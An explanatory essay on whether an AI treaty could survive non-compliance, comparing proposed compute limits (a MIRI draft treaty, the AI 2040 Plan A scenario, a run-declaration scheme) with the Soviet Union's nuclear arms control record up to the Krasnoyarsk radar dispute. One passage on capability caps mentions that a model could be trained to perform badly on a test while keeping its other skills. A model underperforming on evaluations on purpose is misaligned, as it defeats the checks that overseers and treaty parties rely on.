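# AI Treaties and States That Would Not Comply: The Soviet Union as a Reference Case

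## What would an AI treaty limit, and what does non-compliance mean?

Under an AI treaty, states would agree to limit how they develop or use artificial intelligence, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles. A common objection to such proposals is that the Soviets did not comply with arms control, so China or Russia would not comply with an AI treaty.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. American courts would hold American firms to the limits, they say, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed them. They see the same pattern in Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and in Soviet nuclear arms control. They argue that China also favours limits because it is behind in models and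 hardware, and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up.

### How a treaty binds a state

No international police force can make states keep a treaty. A treaty binds a state because the state consented to it, usually in two steps. A government first signs the text, which signals support. It becomes a party, a state bound by the treaty, only when it later ratifies the text, often after a vote in parliament. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, points out that the Vienna Convention, the general law of treaties, obliges signatories not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose even before they ratify it.

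The first binding treaty on AI has been signed but has not taken effect. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China or Russia. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and so far only the European Union has ratified it. Even in force, it would not cap AI development. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects its exemptions for most private-sector activity to weaken it.

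As of December 2026, no treaty limiting AI development is in force. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments on 23 November to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue and open a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks declined to call these steps arms control because they restrain neither side and include no way for either to verify what the other does.

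Once a treaty is in force, parties comply mainly out of reciprocity. Each keeps the limits because the others do, and expects them to stop if it stops. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) states that restraint on AI is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too. One-sided restraint is a different proposal, but people constantly confuse the two. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a US–China agreement repeatedly explains that both countries would pause, but the opponent keeps responding as if America would pause alone.

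How fragile reciprocity is depends on what the parties want. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, mentions two possibilities from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by breaking the rules whatever the other does, so only the prospect that the other will catch it and respond holds it back. In an assurance game, each state prefers to keep the rules as long as the other does, and breaks them mainly out of fear that the other is about to. Weak verification makes cheating safer in the first game and that fear more reasonable in the second. China, as Dodge and Hochberg describe it, is plainly in a prisoner's dilemma.

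Arms control treaties have also usually let a party leave. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles. The United States withdrew from it in June 2002, saying that it needed such defences against terrorists and "rogue states". The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required six months' notice. The United States, which had accused Russia since 2014 of developing a cruise missile that the treaty forbade, gave notice on 2 February 2019 and left on 2 August, according to the Arms Control Association. The right to leave may be what persuades a wary government to sign a treaty in the first place.

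### Four kinds of non-compliance

"They would not comply" can mean at least four things, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing about the others.

A state can refuse to sign, and if the others will not go ahead without it, there is no treaty. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. On the American side, the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talking to Beijing and signing nothing. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI-risk firm Gladstone AI, told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that a treaty is a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. Better inspections do little to persuade a government that objects to the deal itself.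 The useful questions are which terms each government would accept today, and why Moscow signed some agreements and rejected others.

A state can also defect, which means signing and ratifying a treaty, then breaking its limits while claiming to keep them. Dodge and Hochberg worry about defection by China, which can happen only if China signs, whereas Salib worries that it won't sign. The two worries could hardly both be right about the same treaty, though they could be right about different ones. In AI, the most likely form of defection is a covert project, in which a party hides its development from the others.

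Sources disagree about whether the Soviet Union is a good example of defection. Dodge and Hochberg call the Soviet and Russian compliance record extremely poor, while Baker writes that most observers think Washington and Moscow mostly complied with the treaties limiting their nuclear arsenals. Part of the disagreement probably comes from scope, since Dodge and Hochberg cite a State Department report on arms control commitments of every kind and Baker is judging one family of nuclear treaties. Soviet compliance needs to be assessed agreement by agreement. For an AI treaty, it also matters what a party would gain by cheating and whether anyone would notice.

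A party can also leave the treaty openly. If it gives notice, it deceives nobody and the others can start preparing the same day, though they still lose the protection that the limits gave them. A breakout is worse, because it is a violation, secret or open, that aims at a decisive lead before the others can respond. Six months' notice might be enough when the others can respond by building another missile. It is less clear that it would be enough for AI, so a lot depends on what the remaining parties have ready.

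Finally, a state can break no promise by staying outside a treaty that other states are keeping, and build alone. France and China did not join the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and neither joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, until 1992, according to Masters and Baumgartner in *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control*. That treaty now has 190 parties, and Baker counts four states that developed nuclear weapons outside it, one of which had joined and then left. A speaker in the Canadian parliament, quoted on openparliament.ca, asked whether the members of an AI treaty would just watch while their adversaries went ahead if Russia or China stayed out. The answer depends on how much an outsider can build without the parties' chips, machines and customers.

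### Arms control between enemies

The people who developed the theory of arms control around 1960 took hostility between the parties as given, whereas the Soviet objection treats it as the reason agreements fail. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) reprints the definition that most of the field still uses, from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Schelling and Halperin treat arms control as part of military strategy, based on the recognition that potential enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither side wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. Cooperation of this kind requires a shared interest, but not friendship or trust.

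Arms control also does not have to mean fewer weapons. *The Future of Arms Control*, from the same period, says outright that it is not clear the level of armament must fall. The first US–Soviet limits on offensive missiles, in the 1972 Interim Agreement, support this caution. They allowed the Soviet Union to go from a base level of 740 launch tubes for submarine missiles up to a ceiling of 950, provided it scrapped older launchers as it built new ones.

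The main agreements that the two countries signed between 1963 and 1991, several of them together with other states, were these:

| Signed | Agreement | What it limited |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water |
| 1967 | Outer Space Treaty | Nuclear and other mass-destruction weapons in orbit |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | The spread of nuclear weapons to states without them |
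| 1972 | Biological Weapons Convention | Developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons |
| 1972 | ABM Treaty | Missile defences: 200 interceptors a side, later 100 |
| 1972 | SALT I Interim Agreement | Silos for long-range missiles and launch tubes on submarines, for five years |
| 1974 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons |
| 1976 | Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | Non-military nuclear explosions above the same size |
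| 1979 | SALT II | Long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers: 2,250 a side (never in force) |
| 1987 | INF Treaty | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
| 1991 | START I | 1,600 missiles and bombers a side, carrying at most 6,000 warheads |

The United States and the Soviet Union sometimes pledged to observe limits that were not legally in force. SALT II never took effect, because President Carter asked the Senate to set it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, yet both governments pledged to observe it. President Reagan said in May 1986 that he would no longer base decisions on it. *Nuclear Arms Control Agreements Since 1959*, a 1987 list in the Los Angeles Times, describes the two test limits of the 1970s as also unratified, with both sides pledged to keep to the terms. These pledges do not prove that either side complied, but they suggest that each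 saw some use in the limits even when the law did not require them.

The missile agreements of the 1970s also counted large objects, such as silos, submarines and bombers, that satellites can photograph. Each party could therefore monitor compliance without the other's help, using its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools, known as national technical means. SALT I did not limit warheads, which are small and easy to keep indoors. The INF Treaty was the first US–Soviet missile treaty to include on-site inspection, in which foreign inspectors visit a facility under agreed rules.

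### What there is to count in AI

Anyone drafting an AI treaty has to find something to limit that other states can check, as they could check missile silos. An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers. In training, computers pass huge amounts of text and other data through the model, measure how far off its predictions are, adjust the numbers slightly and repeat. Once training ends, the developer runs the model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, but with enough users the total becomes very large.

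Compute is the usual word for the chips and running time that both activities need. The basic unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and the number of FLOP that went into training measures a model's training compute. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ FLOP, a round number chosen for the arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a chip built for AI, performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in this kind of work, and in practice perhaps 40% of that. The run then needs

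10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds,

or about 8,000 years on one chip. With 30,000 chips working together it takes a little over three months. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same capacity.

This is why frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of a given time, needs thousands of specialised chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that the computing power used for training roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Those twenty doublings amount to about a million-fold increase.

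Very few firms can supply such chips. Nvidia designs most of them. According to the Scientific Advisory Board, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. China has its own, weaker chip industry.

The Board builds verification around compute because developers cannot do without it, it sits in big data centres that are hard to overlook, it can be measured, and a supplier can withhold it. Data and algorithms are less suitable because anyone can copy them. Nuclear inspectors made a similar choice. Baker explains that they track uranium and plutonium because obtaining weapon-grade material is the hardest step in making a bomb, and because the material is rare and gives off radiation.

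Most proposals therefore count chips or training compute. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes a ban on large-scale training, monitored by an international body. Baker describes a milder rule that would allow a large training run only after an independent safety auditor had approved it. Another would stop a run if the model's hacking skills reached a set level. Even these rules depend on tracking compute, because someone has to know that a large run is happening before they can ask what it is producing.

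Compute remains an imperfect stand-in for what people are worried about. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer FLOP, so Baker notes that any threshold would need regular updating. Chips also have both permitted and forbidden uses. Dodge and Hochberg stress that the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, and an inspector taking inventory would see no change. This is a serious problem for a treaty that tries to limit uses of AI, but less of a problem for a cap on training, which restricts the size of the run.

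Their own alternative, which relies on the same bottleneck, is for the United States and its allies to deny China chips and chip-making tools. They concede that some still get through. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Smuggling would also be a problem for a treaty, though not in quite the same way. Export controls don't require the buyer's government to disclose what it has. A treaty could require each party to declare its large data centres, and an undeclared one would then be a violation whatever it was running.

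## What agreements have been proposed?

Declaring large data centres is among the lightest duties an AI treaty could impose. Three proposals written by researchers would restrict AI development to different degrees. The strictest, a draft treaty from November 2025, would stop frontier development until it can go ahead safely, possibly for decades. A plan from July 2026 would let development continue at a pace that Washington and Beijing set together. An outline from August 2026 would set no pace and would only make each side's large training runs visible to the other.

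### A treaty to halt development

The strictest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group. Its researchers fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a full treaty text with a commentary on each article. Its core is a set of limits on training compute:

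| Training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval in advance and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than two years |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, on a model older than the treaty | Banned | More than ten weeks |

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low because they expect better algorithms to get more out of the same compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit, and the 10²⁶ FLOP run in the earlier example would be a hundred times the limit. The separate rule for older models covers the 50 to 100 that had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are free to download, so nobody can recall them, but a treaty could still stop developers from building much on top of them.

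Parties would also have to keep any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility. Each government would have 120 days to find and register these clusters on its territory. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can reach the monitored range of training compute in a week, but someone hiding them would need two years to reach the banned range.

Limits on chips and FLOP would not work for long by themselves, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP could, after four years, match one that took 3⁴ × 10²⁴, or about 8 × 10²⁵, at the start. To prevent this, the draft restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose models, training spread across many small sites, and faster AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery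 or climate modelling, could continue. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop AI from advancing.

The United States and China would run the treaty. They would be the first members of an executive council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto anything the treaty's technical body decides. A training run in the monitored band would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Other parties could suggest amendments, but only the council could adopt them.

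The council decides by consensus and must approve any inspection of a suspected secret site, so as drafted the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Either country could apparently also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to keep monitoring each other with their own intelligence services. In a dispute between them, what those services find may matter more than anything the council does.

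The draft also sets out how the parties should treat a non-signatory. They would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines for making them, and would need permission to sell it other advanced chips. A non-signatory could still rent computing power in monitored data centres abroad, although the commentary mentions ending that access too. The intended bargain is that states join in exchange for access to chips. The draft allows sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against a state that tried to build superintelligence anyway. Parties would promise not to retaliate against one another for such actions, but a non-signatory would not be bound by that promise.

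Taiwan needs special handling in an AI treaty because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

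The treaty would have no end date. A party could leave with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula that older arms treaties also use. During those months, it would have to send its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment abroad or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it would face the same measures as any other non-signatory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the precedents they found. A government that left the INF Treaty, for example, could start building missiles again. If wary governments sign treaties because they can withdraw, terms this harsh could deter some of them.

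### Plan A: slowing down together

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario, not a legal text. It was published by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario in which AI development runs out of control. *Plan A* describes, year by year, a world in which the American government chooses well and other governments pursue their own interests. It is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July that the aim is to delay superintelligence to 2040. In the scenario, it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

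*Executive summary* (2026) outlines the plan, under which the United States and China would declare their compute, pause training, negotiate, and then resume with their research open to view. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an unofficial account by Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who wrote some of the plan's text, gives more detail. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips by telling the few firms that design and make them to sell only to licensed customers. They would also trace the chips already sold and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors could see what the other was doing.

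Existing companies would keep training models there, up to a capability ceiling that both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s the two governments would hold the ceiling at about the level of the most gifted humans. They would use those models to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals that people intend. Around 2040, if researchers were very sure that they had solved alignment, governments would give AI systems the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while humans stayed in charge of ordinary policy.

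Alexander opposes taking longer mainly because the deal would probably fall apart. Hidden chips would also have more time to produce something dangerous, and better technology would eventually let a small laboratory do what now takes a huge data centre. MIRI's treaty has unlimited duration, so it has to withstand all of these problems for as long as alignment takes.

Other countries would join Plan A later, as observers with almost no voting power. In return for following the rules, they would get data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls this a nice gesture more than a necessity, because he thinks no other country could do much with AI on its own. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project.

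The plan differs most sharply from MIRI's treaty in its approach to research. MIRI would restrict dangerous research, while Plan A would have companies publish theirs. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) explains in its subtitle that people could then learn which practices are frightening and stop them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that advances in AI have mostly spread because researchers gave them away, and wanted to limit the most advanced knowledge to people with security clearances. One of the plan's authors replied that this secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether a model is safe. Another commenter pointed out that if only the two governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret. This last point seems the strongest for a treaty between rivals, since governments are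 the most likely to cheat.

### Settling disagreements

Plan A describes in detail how each side would see the other's work and could destroy the other's compute if the deal collapsed. It gives far less detail on how they would decide what to allow. This is the main objection in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), which draws its evidence from the scenario itself. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way for a model to keep learning after its release. The method could be worth a lot of money, but it would undermine safety testing, which examines a model before release and relies on the model not gaining new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute goes up to the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and yell until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that covers both countries.

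The critic sees this as roughly how rivals settle disputes without an agreement. Agreements normally limit how much is decided by raw bargaining power, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. Two governments that had put their economies at each other's mercy would want to know what steps come between a complaint and mutual destruction. The critic also doubts that the gap is an oversight, because with only two members there is no tie-breaker, and neither would gladly give a third country the deciding vote. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) similarly argues that a common danger does not settle who sets the capability thresholds or who inspects sites with military links.

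One of the plan's authors replied under the first critique that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better one if someone proposed it. Even without one, the author wrote, open research and the mutual threat would be a significant improvement on the present. The critic responded that leaders would be trading a vague danger from AI for a definite one from their greatest rival. The author may well be right that a loose deal is better than none, but a government still has little reason to sign before it knows what happens if it loses a dispute.

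MIRI's draft offers one way to fill the gap. It would limit monitored training runs to techniques on an approved list, and either power could veto an addition. The Americans could therefore keep the Chinese company's method off the list. This rule always favours caution, which suits a treaty meant to halt development. It would suit Plan A less well, because either country could veto raising the capability ceiling whenever the other stood to gain more from it.

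### Declaring runs without capping them

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) avoids much of this argument by leaving out the cap. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of compute, which he does not specify, and allow monitoring of it. A run of any size would be allowed if it were declared and monitored.

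National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat that the two governments jointly control would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if they did not match. The governments would agree beforehand which breaches are significant and what the consequences would be. The secretariat would mostly have to settle a factual question, whether someone had declared a run, whereas Plan A's regulators would have to agree on whether a method was safe.

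Each side gets warning of the other's progress from this. Daley thinks both might want that if they expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A country in the lead that expected a monopoly would have no reason to announce its next step. The arrangement also does little for anyone who worries mainly about the AI itself, since two countries could watch each other build something dangerous and both continue.

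Daley limits the design to two countries for simplicity and does not propose using it as is. A real version would need other states that host chips and cloud services to cooperate, but he sets no terms for states that refuse. He also sets no end date, though a party has less to escape from when there is no cap.

### What to count

All three designs track chips or training compute, although the main concern behind them is what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but they limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas a developer can estimate the FLOP in advance. Daley adds that a large training run leaves evidence before the model is finished.

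Daley does not expect this to last. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can gain new abilities from extra computing during use, with no new training run to declare. He therefore treats training compute as a warning indicator and expects the parties to change what they monitor as the technology changes.

A limit on the number of chips would restrict both training and use, but algorithms would keep improving. Plan A would instead let the number of chips grow while holding back software. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) argues that this would make a collapse of the deal much more dangerous. By its figures, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, about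 five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would go 5² = 25 times faster than it would have without the extra chips, so a process that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would go 5⁴ = 625 times faster, and the same process would take less than a day.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026) agrees that a breakdown is a bigger danger than secret projects, but still defends letting compute grow, provided that the parties prepare to destroy it. A contributor to the plan, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, preferred to restrict the supply of chips heavily and let algorithms improve more slowly as a result, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years. The disagreement is partly about how the deal is likely to fail. Spare chips are most dangerous if a party leaves openly and races, and better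 algorithms if a party stays in and hides a small cluster.

A limit on ability would avoid this trade-off, if anyone could measure ability well enough. One possible yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a text of N words and gives the i-th word a probability pᵢ before seeing it. Then

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ].

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on ability would set a minimum perplexity. Developers already track a closely related number during training and could in principle stop a run when it reached the limit.

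However, perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable. A cap based on it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make the model much better at those tasks without making it better at predicting text. The problem would arise even if companies wanted the cap to work. It would be worse between governments that suspect each other of cheating, because a developer could train a model to do badly on the test text while keeping its other skills. A FLOP count is a cruder measure, but it does not depend on how the model performs on a test.

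### When to lift the limits

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked for guidance on ending an AI limit in earlier agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None sets specific conditions for ending the agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly cover states that want to leave before then.

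Finke separates conditions for raising a limit from conditions for ending an agreement, and judges both by the same standards. The most important standard is accuracy, meaning that the condition should track a real fall in risk even when companies with money at stake are trying to satisfy it. The less important standards are how much freedom the condition leaves each state, whether everyone can tell that it has been met, and whether earlier treaties have used something like it.

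A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedent. But it has no connection to the risk, and developers who expect it to lapse can use the wait to prepare to race. A council of experts could judge the risk itself, but governments might not accept its answer, especially if they cared more about unemployment and the council cared more about extinction. Finke also considers giving the council a list of technical problems to mark as solved, as mathematicians do with prize problems. Agreeing on whether a problem was solved would be easier than agreeing on the risk, though the approach would work only if the list contained the right problems.

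MIRI's suggested conditions depend heavily on expert judgement. Scher and colleagues mention a research field with years of success on alignment, an established consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. These conditions might reflect the risk well, but rival governments could argue for years over whether a consensus exists. Under the draft, the United States and China would both have to agree before the ceiling could be raised permanently. If one refused, the other could only wait or withdraw, and it would lose its chips if it withdrew.

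Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint. A new organisation would start work when the period begins and specify the conditions for safe development by the time it ends. In extraordinary circumstances, states could withdraw early with four months' notice, whereas MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, requires a year. Finke bases the four months on a scenario in which a non-signatory obtains enough chips to match the leaders and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so parties that gave notice at once could resume training by the time the new one opened. Scher and colleagues want the longer period so that the other parties can make sure the departing state has given up its chips. A year's notice could keep the parties from resuming training while an outsider caught up, but four months might be too short to remove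 the chips from a state that was leaving in order to race.

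## Did the Soviet Union keep its nuclear agreements?

A withdrawal clause matters only if the parties keep to the limits until they leave. People who doubt that China would keep to them often point to the Soviet Union, whose nuclear record up to 1991 is mixed. It built a huge radar where a treaty forbade one and denied for six years that this was a violation. It also appears to have stayed within a limit on nuclear tests throughout a decade when American officials accused it of exceeding it.

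### The testing moratorium, 1958–61

The first restraint on nuclear weapons was a set of public promises made without a treaty. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it was halting its tests. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, and the three governments agreed to start negotiations on 31 October for a permanent ban. All three held more tests in September and October before the talks began.

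In 1959 the United States extended its suspension of nuclear testing to the end of the year, and the Soviet Union said it would not resume testing until another country did, as Time reported. The American promise then expired, but the United States still held no tests. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in 1960.

On the evening of 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it was resuming nuclear testing. American intelligence had detected this beforehand, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, but the warning was very short. Soviet testing began on 1 September, and forty-five explosions followed in 65 days. A programme of that size must have taken months to prepare, while diplomats were still negotiating a test ban in Geneva. The United States tested underground within weeks, but it had dismantled most of its testing infrastructure and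 did not test in the atmosphere again until the following spring.

Khrushchev broke no treaty and announced what he was doing, but he did go back on a public promise, since neither Washington nor London had tested. Of all the Soviet Union's nuclear agreements, this one ended most like a breakout, and it was also the one with no binding text, notice period or inspectors.

### The test ban of 1963 and the debris that crossed borders

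The Limited Test Ban Treaty still allowed underground nuclear explosions, as long as they did not spread radioactive debris outside the territory of the state that carried them out, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Limited Test Ban Treaty*.

The Soviet Union kept the ban on tests everywhere except underground. Burr and Montford credit the treaty with ending atmospheric testing by the two superpowers, although it also made underground tests routine. Both countries did worse at keeping debris from underground tests within their borders. In January 1965 the Soviet Chagan test caused fallout over Japan, which Physics Today lists as a violation. In 1970 the American Baneberry test opened a 315-foot fissure in the Nevada desert and exposed 86 workers to radiation. Canadian authorities detected particles from it in Canada, according to Beyond Nuclear (2013).

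The Soviet Chagan test and the American Baneberry test both appear to breach the wording of the 1963 treaty, but Baker writes that there have been no clear violations of the test ban treaties. Baker is probably counting only deliberate, forbidden tests. Venting radioactive material gave neither side a military advantage, and a government that wanted to cheat would have tried hard to avoid it.

The leaks also created problems between Washington and Moscow, Beyond Nuclear reports. After a Soviet test on 25 February 1987, the State Department publicly accused Moscow of violating the treaty. It would not say where the debris had landed or how much there was, because answering would reveal how it gathered intelligence, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviet N-test attacked* (1987).

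Two other treaties of the 1960s led to fewer disputes over Soviet compliance. The Soviet Union deployed a missile that could send a warhead part of the way round the Earth, but the United States did not call this a violation of the Outer Space Treaty because the warhead would come down before completing an orbit. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Soviet Union promised not to pass nuclear weapons to other states, and no evidence has emerged that it broke this promise.

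### SALT and the encrypted missile tests

Baker reports that the SALT I agreements of 1972, the Interim Agreement and the ABM Treaty, relied on national technical means alone for verification, because the Soviets had rejected inspections as a cover for espionage. The agreements also created a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could raise complaints in private.

Neither government is widely thought to have tried the most serious violation, keeping far more long-range weapons than the limits allowed. Baker cautions that because neither side seems to have tried this, nobody knows how well the monitoring would have detected it.

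Compliance may also have required little of the Soviet Union. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, argue that some of the treaties ratified choices that both sides would probably have made anyway. If so, the Soviet Union's good record on launcher numbers is weak evidence of how it would have treated a limit that forced it to change its plans.

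The longest dispute over SALT II concerned telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to its engineers during a test flight. The other side can intercept these signals and use them to work out how heavy a load the missile carries. SALT II banned encrypting telemetry only when doing so impeded verification. The Soviet Union encrypted a great deal of its telemetry, and the Reagan administration called this a violation. Moscow asked the Americans to specify which data they were missing, but they refused because the answer would have revealed what they could intercept.

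A related dispute concerned the SS-25 missile. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light long-range missile, and the Soviet Union had already used its allowance on another. Moscow described the SS-25 as a modernised version of an old missile, but Washington counted it as a second new type. Who was right depended on small differences in size and carrying capacity, which encrypted telemetry made harder to measure.

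The treaty was never in force, so these were at most breaches of a political pledge. Podvig and Woolf trace many of the early compliance disputes to vague treaty language. One example of such language is a rule against encryption that "impedes verification." The INF Treaty and START I avoided some of these disputes by requiring the parties to give each other data they had previously tried to intercept.

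### The Krasnoyarsk radar

Of its nuclear treaties, the Soviet Union most clearly violated the ABM Treaty, which was meant to stop either country from defending its whole territory against missiles. Such a defence needs large radars to track incoming warheads and guide interceptors towards them. The treaty allowed large radars for early warning of an attack, which both countries wanted, but new ones had to be on the edge of the country and face outward so that they could detect approaching missiles but not track them over the interior.

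In 1983 American satellites found a radar under construction near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. It stood deep inside the country and faced north-east, across Soviet territory. Its receiving antenna measured 80 metres by 80 metres.

The Soviet Union chose the Krasnoyarsk site to save money. Its early-warning radars could not detect missiles launched from submarines in part of the Pacific. The radar's manufacturers recommended two sites that would have closed this gap legally, at Norilsk and Yakutsk in the far north and east. The Defence Ministry overruled them because Krasnoyarsk had better railways and power supplies. The CIA had worked out most of this by June 1986 but did not declassify its report until 2000. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, calls the report accurate.

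Washington raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission in 1983 and published its accusation the following year. Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. It also suggested a definition of the country's "periphery" wide enough to include the site. It accused the United States of breaking the same treaty with new early-warning radars in Greenland and England. Podvig and Woolf think this complaint had some technical merit.

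Soviet officials knew their case was bad. In a note dated 24 December 1986, the official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inward. He also wrote that Moscow had given the Americans many explanations about space, which they disputed. The National Security Archive has published a translation.

In 1987 the Soviet government let three members of the US Congress visit the site. They confirmed that the radar's location and direction conflicted with the treaty, and doubted that it would be much use for tracking objects in space. But they largely agreed that it could not have guided interceptors. Soviet representatives later conceded in the commission that the radar was poorly suited to its claimed purpose.

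Moscow then offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Washington refused because this would have restricted the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile defence of American territory. The Soviets also proposed turning the site into a centre for space research. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that, at a review of the treaty in August 1988, the Americans said new nuclear agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone and threatened to declare a material breach. A declaration would have given them legal grounds to abandon the treaty.

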